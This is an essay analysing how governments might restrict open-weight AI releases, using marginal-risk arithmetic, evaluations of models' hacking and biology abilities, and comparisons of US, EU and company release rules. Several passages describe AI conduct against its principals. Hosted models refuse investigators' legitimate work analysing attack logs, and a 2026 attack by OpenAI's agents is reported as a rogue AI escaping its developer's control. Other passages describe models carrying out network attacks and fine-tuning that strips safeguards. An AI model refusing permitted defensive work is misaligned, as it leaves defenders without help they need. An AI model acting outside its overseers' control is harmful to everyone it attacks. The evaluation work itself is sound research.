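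Even writers who disagree about regulation tend to reject general bans. The Tech Policy Press article, which proposes keeping dangerous models off the main hosting sites, calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea". An article in Just Security favours judging models one by one, because general export controls would destroy open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about misuse at home. Another Just Security article, sceptical of controls, says that they "may buy time" but are unlikely to succeed once innovation spreads through open-weight releases. That is a strong criticism of a policy meant to keep a technology from rivals permanently, but a 90-day restriction while a software flaw is being repaired is meant only to buy time.

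A government could renew a 90-day delay repeatedly until it is effectively a ban. An expiry date helps if the government must present new evidence to extend the delay. Evidence that repairs are unfinished and particular systems are still exposed would be a good reason for an extension. It would not be enough to show that the model is still dangerous, because a capable model will always be dangerous to somebody.

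### A biological capability

The case for a short delay depends on the vulnerability being fixed before the delay ends. Suppose instead that the model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, and that an attacker would need 200 days in a laboratory. A 90-day delay moves the earliest attack from day 200 to day 290, but people are just as vulnerable then, because the human immune system cannot be patched like software.

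The nearest equivalent to a repair is a vaccine, but its makers need to know which pathogen to target. Mark and Scher mention that Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that produced a COVID-19 vaccine in record time, began two months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. By then the virus had spread around the world. The police might catch an attacker during 200 days of laboratory work, but they would have to notice him first, and each person who downloads the model is another person they might miss.

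For a capability like this, the last effective chance may be the day of release, and a restriction that expires after 90 days would be almost pointless. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) therefore treat such capabilities like materials for weapons of mass destruction, which governments try to keep from terrorists indefinitely.

An open-ended restriction still needs conditions for ending it. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that DNA companies screen orders and refuse those for known pathogens. This works against anyone who has to order DNA, whichever model they used, but some companies may not screen at all, and a list of known pathogens may miss a newly designed one. If governments closed these gaps, the last effective chance to stop an attack would move from the day of release to the day the attacker places an order, and the reason for withholding the weights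 would be much weaker. The government should therefore review the restriction at fixed intervals and explain each time which defence is still missing and what it has done to build it.

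## Likelihood of harm and the added risk of a release

Nearly any capable model will help somebody commit a crime, so a regulator judging likelihood needs to know how much more harm there would be with the release than without it.

### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. They propose measuring it in six steps, for one kind of misuse at a time. One of their examples is software that looks for security flaws in other software. Attackers use it to break in, and owners use it to find flaws to repair.

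1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse, how somebody would carry it out, and who that person is. A lone hacker and a foreign government have very different resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Hackers have long had fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until it breaks, and Metasploit, a free kit for testing break-ins.
3. Describe the existing defences. Companies run the same tools on their own software, place several defences behind one another, and pay outsiders who report flaws.
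4. Look for evidence of added risk. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had used an open model to automate the search for flaws. Sellers on the dark web advertised such tools, but it was unclear whether these relied on open models.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. Researchers had already used language models to improve a popular fuzzer, and defenders can see much more of their own systems than an attacker can.
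6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that improving models would not tip the balance sharply towards attackers.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low for hacking. They reached the opposite conclusion about open image models that make fake sexual pictures of real people, so the method does not always favour release. The conclusion about hacking depended on the assumptions in step six, and models have become much better at hacking since 2024.

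"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) checks seven published studies of misuse against its six-step framework for assessing risk and finds six of them incomplete. An incomplete study may still be correct, but it does not show on its own that open models add risk. One of the seven concerned biological weapons. Open models can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can the internet, so a study that ignores the internet cannot show how much risk the model adds.

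### The arithmetic of added harm

Marginal risk can be written as a short formula. Let *p*₁ be an attacker's chance of success with the new model, *p*₀ the chance without it, and *N* the number of people who try. Then

extra successful attacks = *N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀).

Suppose 100 people try to break into hospital networks, and a new model raises each one's chance of success from 2% to 5%. (All figures in this part of the argument are invented.) The release adds three successful attacks to the two that would have happened anyway. But an easier crime may also attract more criminals. If 200 people try after the release, ten succeed, and the release has added eight successful attacks. The fuller formula is *N*₁*p*₁ − *N*₀*p*₀, which uses separate numbers of attackers with and without the release.

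The formula explains why similar improvements in success rates matter differently for different crimes. If 100,000 people send scam messages, raising their success rate by one percentage point produces 1,000 more successful scammers. If ten people are trying to make a pathogen, a rise of two points produces 0.2 extra attacks on average. The harm per attack is a separate quantity, and for pathogens it is the most important one.

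Experiments can estimate the difference between *p*₁ and *p*₀ for some tasks, but *N* is mostly unknown. Casper and colleagues point out that people use open-weight models in so many scattered places that researchers struggle to learn who uses them, for what, and with what results. Nobody can therefore calculate the base rate at which people with a comparable model have used it to commit a serious crime.

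### The choice of baseline

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which drew on experts from 30 countries, described broad agreement by January 2025 that the risks of openness should be judged against "existing alternatives such as closed models or other technologies". Estimates of the added risk can differ greatly depending on which alternative is used. In the table below, 1,000 attackers each have a 6% chance of success with a new open-weight model.

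| What the attackers would otherwise use | Chance without the new model | Extra successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Web search and ordinary hacking tools | 2% | 40 |
| A hosted model with safeguards | 3% | 30 |
| The best open-weight model already public | 5% | 10 |

The right row is the one for whatever attackers would use if the developer withheld the weights. Since they can choose among all three options, this will usually be the most useful one they can get, which in this example is the older open-weight model. A developer will tend to prefer the bottom row, and an opponent of the release the top one.

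A model's usefulness to criminals depends on its price as well as its ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body. One long simulated attack cost roughly $85 with the closed model Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek V4-Pro was weaker in that attack, but a criminal could afford about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

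Closed models are the hardest baseline to use. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that they are safe, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) documents that attackers keep finding ways around their safeguards. But a company that hosts a model can ban a user halfway through an attack. A fair comparison would therefore test the closed model under the conditions a criminal would face, with its safeguards on and a risk of losing the account. Testers often switch the safeguards off to measure what the model can do at its best. That is the right way to compare abilities, but it overstates what the public can get from the closed model and so understates the risk that an open-weight release adds.

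The baseline also changes over time. If a rival is going to publish an equally good model in four months, withholding this one prevents at most four months of extra attacks. But the rival may be waiting to see what this developer does. If each justifies its release by predicting the other's, both models come out, even though neither might have otherwise. A regulator should accept a rival's model as grounds for release when that model is already public, and be much more sceptical when it is only expected.

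### Many small increases

Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of success with the best public model, and a regulator blocks any release that raises this chance by more than two percentage points over the best model already public. If developers then release twenty models, each adding one point, all of them pass and the attacker's chance rises to 22%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that total risk can grow substantially in this way even though the added risk of each release looks acceptable.

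Defenders of the marginal risk standard can reply that blocking the twentieth model would prevent only one point of the increase, because the other nineteen would still be in circulation. This is correct and a good reason not to blame the last developer for the whole series. But a regulator also sets the rule for everybody's releases. The effect of that rule is the difference between the whole series being released and none of it being released, at least for the developers the regulator can reach.

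One remedy is to compare every model with what was public on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2025. This would reveal the accumulation, but it would also block a new model that was no better than twenty others anybody could download. Blocking it would do nothing for safety and would deprive people of whatever it did well.

The example also assumes that defenders do nothing while attackers improve. If companies repair the flaws that each model can find before the next one appears, the attacker's chance may hardly rise. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether open releases make society safer or more dangerous depends largely on whether defenders keep pace with attackers. The framework, written by staff at Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, recommends that developers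 periodically review whether the accumulated increase in risk calls for a different release threshold. That is sensible, but it leaves the review to companies that want to publish, and the framework does not specify how large an increase would be too much.

It would be better to keep both measurements. The regulator should use the current baseline to decide whether a particular release adds enough risk to be stopped, and the fixed baseline to identify when the series as a whole has become too dangerous for existing defences to handle. At that point, either the rule for future releases needs to change or the defences need more funding.

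### Biology: written tests and laboratory work

The best evidence on whether models help novices with dangerous biology comes from a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use language models, and the other had only the internet.

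The language models did not help people complete the core of the work. About four people (5.2%) in the group with models completed it, compared with about five (6.6%) in the internet group. But the researchers saw some signs of help with individual tasks. The group with models did better in four of the five, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, although even that difference could have been due to chance. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that a model made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with both a modest hindrance and a doubling.

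These numbers are small, and they concern only novices. A trained biologist who lacks one skill might gain more from a model, or might not need it. The participants also used models from 2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with the much stronger models of 2026. The trial compared models with the internet, so it did not measure what one more open-weight release adds when similar models are already public. Still, it is a great improvement on earlier work. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which models gave people no significant advantage over the internet for finding the information needed for a biological attack, and they note that information may not be the main obstacle.

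Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it retrained the model as a malicious user might and measured what the altered versions could do. For open weights, this worst-case testing is better than testing the model as released, because people do retrain open-weight models to disable their safeguards. Casper and colleagues count thousands of models altered this way. OpenAI reported that its altered versions did not reach the company's threshold for high capability.

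Worst-case testing has limits. OpenAI's staff stood in for the attackers, and somebody with better data or a new training method might get more out of the same weights. The tests also measured answers rather than the ability to carry out the work. Zhang reports that on the test of practical biological knowledge, the best models, open and closed, scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. In the same summer, novices with language models were no more likely than novices without them to complete Hong's laboratory tasks. A high score on a written test is therefore weak evidence that a novice could do the work with a model's help, at least for models of that generation.

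### Cyberattacks: lag figures and simulated networks

Computer attacks are easier to test, because a model can carry out the whole attack on a simulated network. For its July 2026 comparison, AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. A technically minded person with no security training could do some of the tasks, while eight normally require more than ten years' experience. The best open-weight model tested, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

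AISI also ran a longer test called The Last Ones, in which a model attacks an imitation company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Overall, AISI therefore estimates a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

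Epoch AI, a research institute, has estimated a longer lag for general ability, which Zhang reports as six months to a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on an Epoch index that combines 39 benchmarks. An average over so many skills is of little use for judging one kind of misuse. AISI likewise cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results.

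Defenders can use the lag between closed and open-weight models to estimate how long they have to prepare, but the lag does not measure added risk, because models four months apart can be nearly equal or very different in ability. In April 2026, the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. With a lag of four to seven months, open-weight equivalents would arrive between August and November, but AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

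In July 2026 AISI also tested Kimi K3 with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares the model with older open-weight models and the best closed ones. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running any code it likes on the target, but the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

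On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had already done so, two of them in six and seven attempts out of ten. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison with those models shows how far Kimi K3 trails them in ability, and GLM-5.2 is the better baseline for what Kimi K3's release added to a criminal's options.

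One success in ten attempts is also a rough figure, and the true rate could be below 1% or above 40%. More importantly, the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders had deliberately left a path through it. The model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it has access. That is worrying for small companies, but the test does not measure how often such attacks would succeed in practice.

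Irregular's separate evaluation, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, also found the model much more reliable over long attacks than the open-weight models the company had tested before, but it had no verified successes on Irregular's hardest set.

Ding and Anderson describe real-world attacks that used DeepSeek's model. These attacks show that some hackers choose open-weight models, but not that the attacks depended on the model, since the hackers might have succeeded with another tool. *Beyond the Binary* warns against treating the absence of a catastrophe as evidence of safety. That warning is right for the next model, but for models that have been public for years, the absence is at least some evidence that they were not enough to cause one.

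### Defensive uses

A full count of attacks also includes those that a release prevents. Kapoor and colleagues admit that their framework leaves out prevented attacks, because it does not compare the benefits of a release with its marginal risk or account for what people lose when a developer keeps a model closed.

The clearest example of a defensive benefit is Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that investigators needed a model to read large volumes of the attacker's commands and malicious code. The hosted models they tried first refused much of that work. Fortune (2026) identified these as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did* reports that Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, also found them slower and more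 expensive.

The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. The attacker's data and the passwords in it stayed inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident.

The benefits of a release should also be compared with the alternatives. Anthropic could have solved the refusal problem by giving verified investigators a version with looser guardrails, but Hugging Face would still have had to send stolen credentials to another company during an emergency. The open-weight model avoided this, but the case does not show that defenders need the newest one. GLM-5.2 was months behind the closed models that carried out the attack, and it was good enough to analyse their attack. If that is typical, defenders lose little when a developer holds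 back a stronger model for a few months. But one incident cannot show that it is typical, and reading logs is easier than stopping an attack in progress.

GLM-5.2 was also the most capable open-weight hacking model that AISI had tested, and the same knowledge of attacks made it useful to Hugging Face. A developer that removes this knowledge to protect the public will also weaken the model for investigators. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive abilities of new models before release. Moonshot's new model was also better at defence, so developers may be able to separate offensive from defensive abilities to some extent.

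Experts disagree about whether open models help attackers or defenders more. Kapoor and colleagues thought that defenders had the advantage because they have better access to their own systems. Zhang is more pessimistic because an attacker needs only one flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them and cannot yet trust AI tools enough to put them in charge of the most sensitive systems. He cites an early poll in which experts tended to expect attackers to benefit more, at least in the short term.

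Other benefits of open weights cannot be measured in prevented attacks, so a regulator who counts only attacks will treat them as worthless. Researchers who have a model's weights can repeat an experiment after the company retires the hosted version. Speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt an open-weight model to them.

### From monitoring to action

The NTIA's July 2024 report was the American government's main attempt to decide what to do without a base rate for harm. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restricting open-weight models or to conclude that restrictions would never be appropriate. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act on the results. This was reasonable at the time, when the best open-weight models were much weaker than they are now.

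President Biden had ordered NTIA's report, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That July, Trump's AI Action Plan encouraged companies to publish open-weight models. Monitoring continued in a different form through CAISI, which, like NTIA, belongs to the Commerce Department. CAISI published its results on Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot put the weights online. The government therefore had evidence in time, as NTIA had asked. But CAISI made no recommendation, and Moonshot, a Chinese company, did not need American permission. Zhang observes that the British and American governments both recognise restricting open releases as one of the strongest safeguards available, but have no clear mechanism for deciding when to use it.

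Chinese developers and officials have since gone further, with models whose hacking abilities were reduced, DeepSeek's release standard and the proposed export ban. But the evidence is thin even there. The Bulgarian news article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026) cites an October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

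### What "likely" can mean without a base rate

A court could require that the harm be more probable than not, which is the ordinary standard of proof in civil cases. Applying this standard to the harm itself gives absurd results. It would restrict the release of a popular writing model, because someone will almost certainly use it for fraud, but allow the release of a model that adds a 10% chance of an epidemic.

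American courts often ask instead whether a government agency had "substantial evidence" for its conclusion, meaning enough that a reasonable person could accept it. This standard concerns the quality of the proof and does not set how probable the harm must be. It is fairly easy to meet when studies conflict. If a regulator cited the 1.4-fold estimate from Hong's trial and a developer cited the completion rates, a court might find that either had enough evidence.

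Many companies use a capability as a proxy for likelihood. If a model can do a dangerous thing in a test, the developer treats the harm as likely enough to require precautions. DeepSeek's standard works this way. Tse and colleagues would set the dangerous capability level lower for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because more people can misuse it and nobody can monitor them. The main advantage of a proxy is that a developer can measure it before release.

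A capability score leaves out the number of attackers, the defences they face and what they could already do. It can also overstate or understate the ability itself. Written biology tests overstated what novices could do in a laboratory, while AISI thinks its own tests slightly underestimate open-weight models because it did not try to improve the models' performance. Developers also cannot always rule out a danger. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently exclude the possibility that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A rule requiring developers to exclude such possibilities would stop nearly every advanced release.

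The law could avoid much of the difficulty by separating the probability of the harm from the probability that the government is right about the release. The government should have to identify an attacker and the best alternative he would have without the weights, then show it is more likely than not that publishing them would materially raise his chance of success over that alternative. The harm itself can be improbable, and the more severe it would be, the less probable it needs to be. This standard is stricter than substantial evidence because the government would have to persuade the court, not merely present a case the court finds reasonable.

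Trials like Hong's are the best way to prove such a claim, but they are slow. That trial ran in the summer of 2025 and its results appeared the following February, by which time the models were out of date. A regulator could not run a trial for every release, but it could run a few and compare the results with the same models' scores on quick tests to learn which scores predict success. A capability score that had been checked against what people did in the trials would then be a reasonable proxy.

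Until that work exists, a worrying score should justify only a short delay for further testing. For example, tests in July 2026 found that Kimi K3 was a better hacking tool than any open-weight model tested before it, and that its safeguards did not hinder this use. But the tests did not show that it would help criminals break into defended networks more often. A regulator with power over Moonshot could reasonably have asked for a few weeks to repeat the test on a network with working alarms and people watching them, but the evidence would not have supported a ban.

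## How severe the harm must be

A release standard can treat severity as a minimum threshold that a harm must meet to justify a restriction, or as a factor to weigh alongside others such as probability. If a more severe harm can justify a restriction at a lower probability, a regulator needs a way to measure harm and a limit on how far severity can make up for low probability.

A standard can treat severity as a gate or as a weight. A gate sets a minimum severity, and the regulator does not consider a restriction if the worst harm people could plausibly do with the model falls below it, however probable that harm is. Brandeis set a gate in *Whitney* by requiring a serious harm. When severity is a weight, the regulator sets no minimum and multiplies the size of the harm by its probability, as in Learned Hand's formula, so a more severe harm can make up for a lower probability.

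Weighing severity by probability and setting a minimum severity can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose one model is certain to contribute to three deaths a year, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of contributing to 100,000. (These figures, and those for the models compared below, are imaginary.) A regulator who only weighs severity by probability should worry more about the first model, because its expected toll is three deaths and the other's is one. A regulator who considers only harms of at least 50 deaths would ignore the first model and might restrict the second.

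### Two releases with equal expected deaths

Hand had already used this arithmetic for an accident in New York harbour. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), about a barge that broke loose and sank, he reasoned that an owner is negligent if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the injury it would cause, *L*. For a release of weights, *P* is the probability that the release adds, *L* is the number of deaths, and *B* is everything people lose if the developer withholds the model, including research and defensive uses. The formula favours a restriction when

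*P* × *L* > *B*.

Model A gives terrorists a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Model B gives criminals a 1 in 2 chance each year of shutting down hospital computers in an attack that kills 20 patients.

- Model A: 1/10,000 × 100,000 = 10 expected deaths a year.
- Model B: 1/2 × 20 = 10 expected deaths a year.

If withholding either model costs the same, the formula gives the same answer for both.

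Courts would treat Model A and Model B differently. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who wants an injunction before trial must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. A government lawyer might be able to show this for Model B, since witnesses could describe earlier attacks on hospitals. The lawyer would lose on Model A, no matter how many people might die, because the harm is only a possibility.

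The public does not follow the formula either. The psychologist Paul Slovic reported in 1987 that laypeople's perception of risk depends heavily on the potential for catastrophe, whereas experts' judgements follow yearly deaths more closely. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that people either ignore very unlikely events or give them too much weight. Voters might therefore dismiss the risk from Model A for years, then demand a ban soon after an unrelated outbreak.

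Some of this difference in treatment is reasonable. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would overwhelm hospitals, and no insurer could compensate the families, so it may be worse than 5,000 separate attacks that each kill 20. But the estimate for Model B is much easier to check. If Model B had a 1 in 2 chance of causing an attack each year, ten years without an attack would be about a 1 in 1,000 event, so people would soon learn if the estimate was too high. Ten such years would be almost no evidence about the estimate for Model A. The table assumes that withholding Model A does as much harm as 20 deaths a year.

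| True yearly chance of the epidemic | Expected deaths a year | Chance of ten quiet years | Answer from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 99.0% | Restrict |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 99.9% | Release |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 99.99% | Release |

Experience cannot show which of these rows is true, so the formula relies on a guess that nobody can check. The formula is unstable here because a tenfold error in that guess reverses the decision.

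### Tiny chances of enormous harm

The instability gets worse as the feared harm grows. If withholding a model does harm equivalent to 10 deaths a year and the feared harm is the death of all 8 billion people, the formula supports a restriction once the yearly chance exceeds 1 in 800 million, which no test can distinguish from zero. Anyone who can describe a route from a model to human extinction, however far-fetched, could therefore use the formula to justify banning the model.

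Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's version, a mugger promises Pascal a reward tomorrow in return for his wallet today. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false, but the mugger keeps raising the reward until the expected gain exceeds the loss, and Pascal hands over the wallet. A regulator who follows the formula without limit is in Pascal's position. The formula does not even reliably favour caution, because there is also a tiny, unmeasurable chance that somebody will use the released weights to stop a pandemic that would otherwise have killed everyone.

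Governments should take small probabilities of severe harm into account. American nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor core below about 1 in 10,000 a year, and few people think this excessive. But engineers base such estimates on the failure rates of pumps and valves, which they have observed many times, and no comparable record exists for estimating the chance that an AI model will cause an epidemic.

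*Dennis* supports the objection to relying on a severity threshold. The feared harm in that case was so large that its improbability hardly mattered. A severity threshold would not have protected the Communist leaders, because overthrowing a government would meet any threshold. They needed a rule requiring prosecutors to prove how much their teaching had increased the danger.

A rule could require the government to prove that a release would materially raise an attacker's chance of success. A guess of 1 in 800 million could not satisfy it. However, a danger that nobody can yet demonstrate may turn out to be real, and the rule would have allowed the release.

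### Severity gates in American law

California's legislature came closest to giving an American government power over dangerous releases. In August 2024 it passed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. It defined a "critical harm" by a list:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
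- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack, or a series of them, on critical infrastructure;
- the same level of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does what would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The bill did not define mass casualties. It barred a developer from making a covered model available to the public if there was "an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Severity served as a threshold, because the harm had to meet the definition of critical harm. It also affected whether the risk was unreasonable, since American courts usually decide that by weighing a risk's probability and gravity against the burden of avoiding it, much as Hand did. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction.

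SB 1047 would not have banned open weights as such. According to *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page supporting the bill, developers could publish any covered model after testing it and reasonably judging it safe. The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down, but this applied only to copies they controlled, so they could still comply after publishing the weights.

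Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, he then convened a working group that recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and SB 53 was an attempt to turn that advice into law. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53.

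SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The two thresholds are roughly consistent. American agencies value preventing one death at about $13 million when they write safety rules, so $1 billion corresponds to about 75 deaths.

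The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". If hackers used a downloaded open-weight model to attack a power grid and directed it at each step, the attack would seem to fall outside the definition even if hundreds of people died. SB 1047 would have covered the attack because the bill included models that gave precise instructions for such attacks.

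SB 53 applies to published weights because its definition of deployment includes making a model available for modification and copying. A developer must publish a report on a new model by the day it deploys it. A large developer, with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must also publish a safety framework and follow it. But the law does not ban releasing a dangerous model. At most, it requires a large developer to follow its own framework. If that framework ruled out publishing weights above a certain level of risk, publishing them would break the law. The company could avoid this by changing its framework, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

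The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed was closer to SB 1047. Its threshold was 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damages (AGORA, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*). A large developer could not deploy a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm (Hunton, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). The governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and the final amendment is dated 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

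The amendment replaced both the gate and the ban. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and adds that a fall in share value does not count as property damage. It also removed a rule about misuse that, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), would have required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and those activities to be a "substantial factor" in it. That rule was a sensible limit on a ban, but it was less necessary without one.

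New York forbids a large developer to deploy a model without a current disclosure statement, which identifies the company, its main owners and its contact people. The company must also pay a share of the regulator's costs. These requirements don't depend on what the model can do, so they don't stop a developer that has filed and paid from publishing a very dangerous model. The attorney general can also seek up to $1 million in penalties for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including a failure to follow the company's own framework.

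Illinois followed in July 2026 with the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315), which has the same gate as California's law and a disclosure statement like New York's. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), neither of the other two states has an equivalent. The auditor reports on whether the company has complied with the law but cannot block a model's release.

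All these texts leave out harm from information that people could get elsewhere, but they differ on what counts as available elsewhere. SB 53 and the laws modelled on it exclude information only if it is available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the statutory term for a broad, general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore cannot excuse its release by pointing to an older open-weight model that gives the same answers. That is a good rule for disclosure, but it would be too strict for a ban, which should depend on what the release adds to the models already public.

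### The European rules for open models

The European Union's AI Act sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* reproduces the Act's definition of systemic risk, which is a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market because of their reach, or because of foreseeable negative effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The risk must be able to spread at scale, but it doesn't have to involve a single event. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, but the developer can try to rebut the presumption.

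The rules apply to both paid and free models. The European Commission confirms that they also bind providers outside the EU, so a Chinese company that publishes weights for European users is covered. Providers of open models without systemic risk are exempt from most documentation duties, but they still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the training content. This exemption ends once a model poses systemic risk. The provider must then also notify the Commission, assess and mitigate the risks, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep the model secure (IEU Monitoring, 2024).

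Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses. The Commission must have a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk before it can request mitigation measures, but the clause on restriction and withdrawal requires only that the request be necessary and appropriate.

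Of the enacted laws compared here, only the EU AI Act lets an authority stop a release because the model is dangerous. This power works better for hosted models than for open weights. The Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, so the Commission will probably act after a release, when it can stop only new downloads from the official page.

| Text | Harm that counts | Single event needed? | Main duty | Can it stop a release of weights? |
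|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage for some harms | No | Test the model, and do not release it at unreasonable risk | It would have |
| SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Yes | Publish and follow a framework, and report on new models | Only if the company's framework rules the release out |
| RAISE Act as amended | As in SB 53 | Yes | As in SB 53, plus a disclosure statement | As in SB 53, or if the statement is missing |
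| Illinois SB 315 | As in SB 53 | Yes | As in New York, plus a yearly audit | As in New York |
| EU, open model without systemic risk | No severity test | No | Copyright policy and training summary | In principle, if the provider breaks those duties |
| EU, open model with systemic risk | Significant effects, with no figure | No | Assess and mitigate risks, and report incidents | Yes, at the Commission's request |

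### Where companies would withhold weights

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 has the most explicit rule about release. It lists catastrophic outcomes involving cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Meta would not release a model that gave significant help towards one of these outcomes, and would stop developing a model that uniquely enabled one if it could not reduce the risk. The framework gives no casualty figure. One of its outcomes is widespread economic damage from large-scale scams. No American statute on the list would cover this unless a model ran the scams by itself and a single incident cost over $1 billion.

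The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI could deploy a model with "High" capability in a risk area only if safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of such harm. Many of those safeguards, such as banning accounts, do not work once someone has downloaded the weights. In practice, "High" was therefore close to an upper limit for open release, which is why OpenAI measured its deliberately altered versions of gpt-oss against that level.

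The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework identifies critical capability levels, some of which refer to additional expected harm at a severe scale. This is Hand's multiplication of probability by harm, without numbers. The framework requires a safety review before general deployment of a model that reaches such a level, but it does not appear to set a separate level for publishing weights, although Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models. Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, and its policy calls for strong protection against their theft once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Publishing the weights would defeat that protection, so that level is an implied limit on release.

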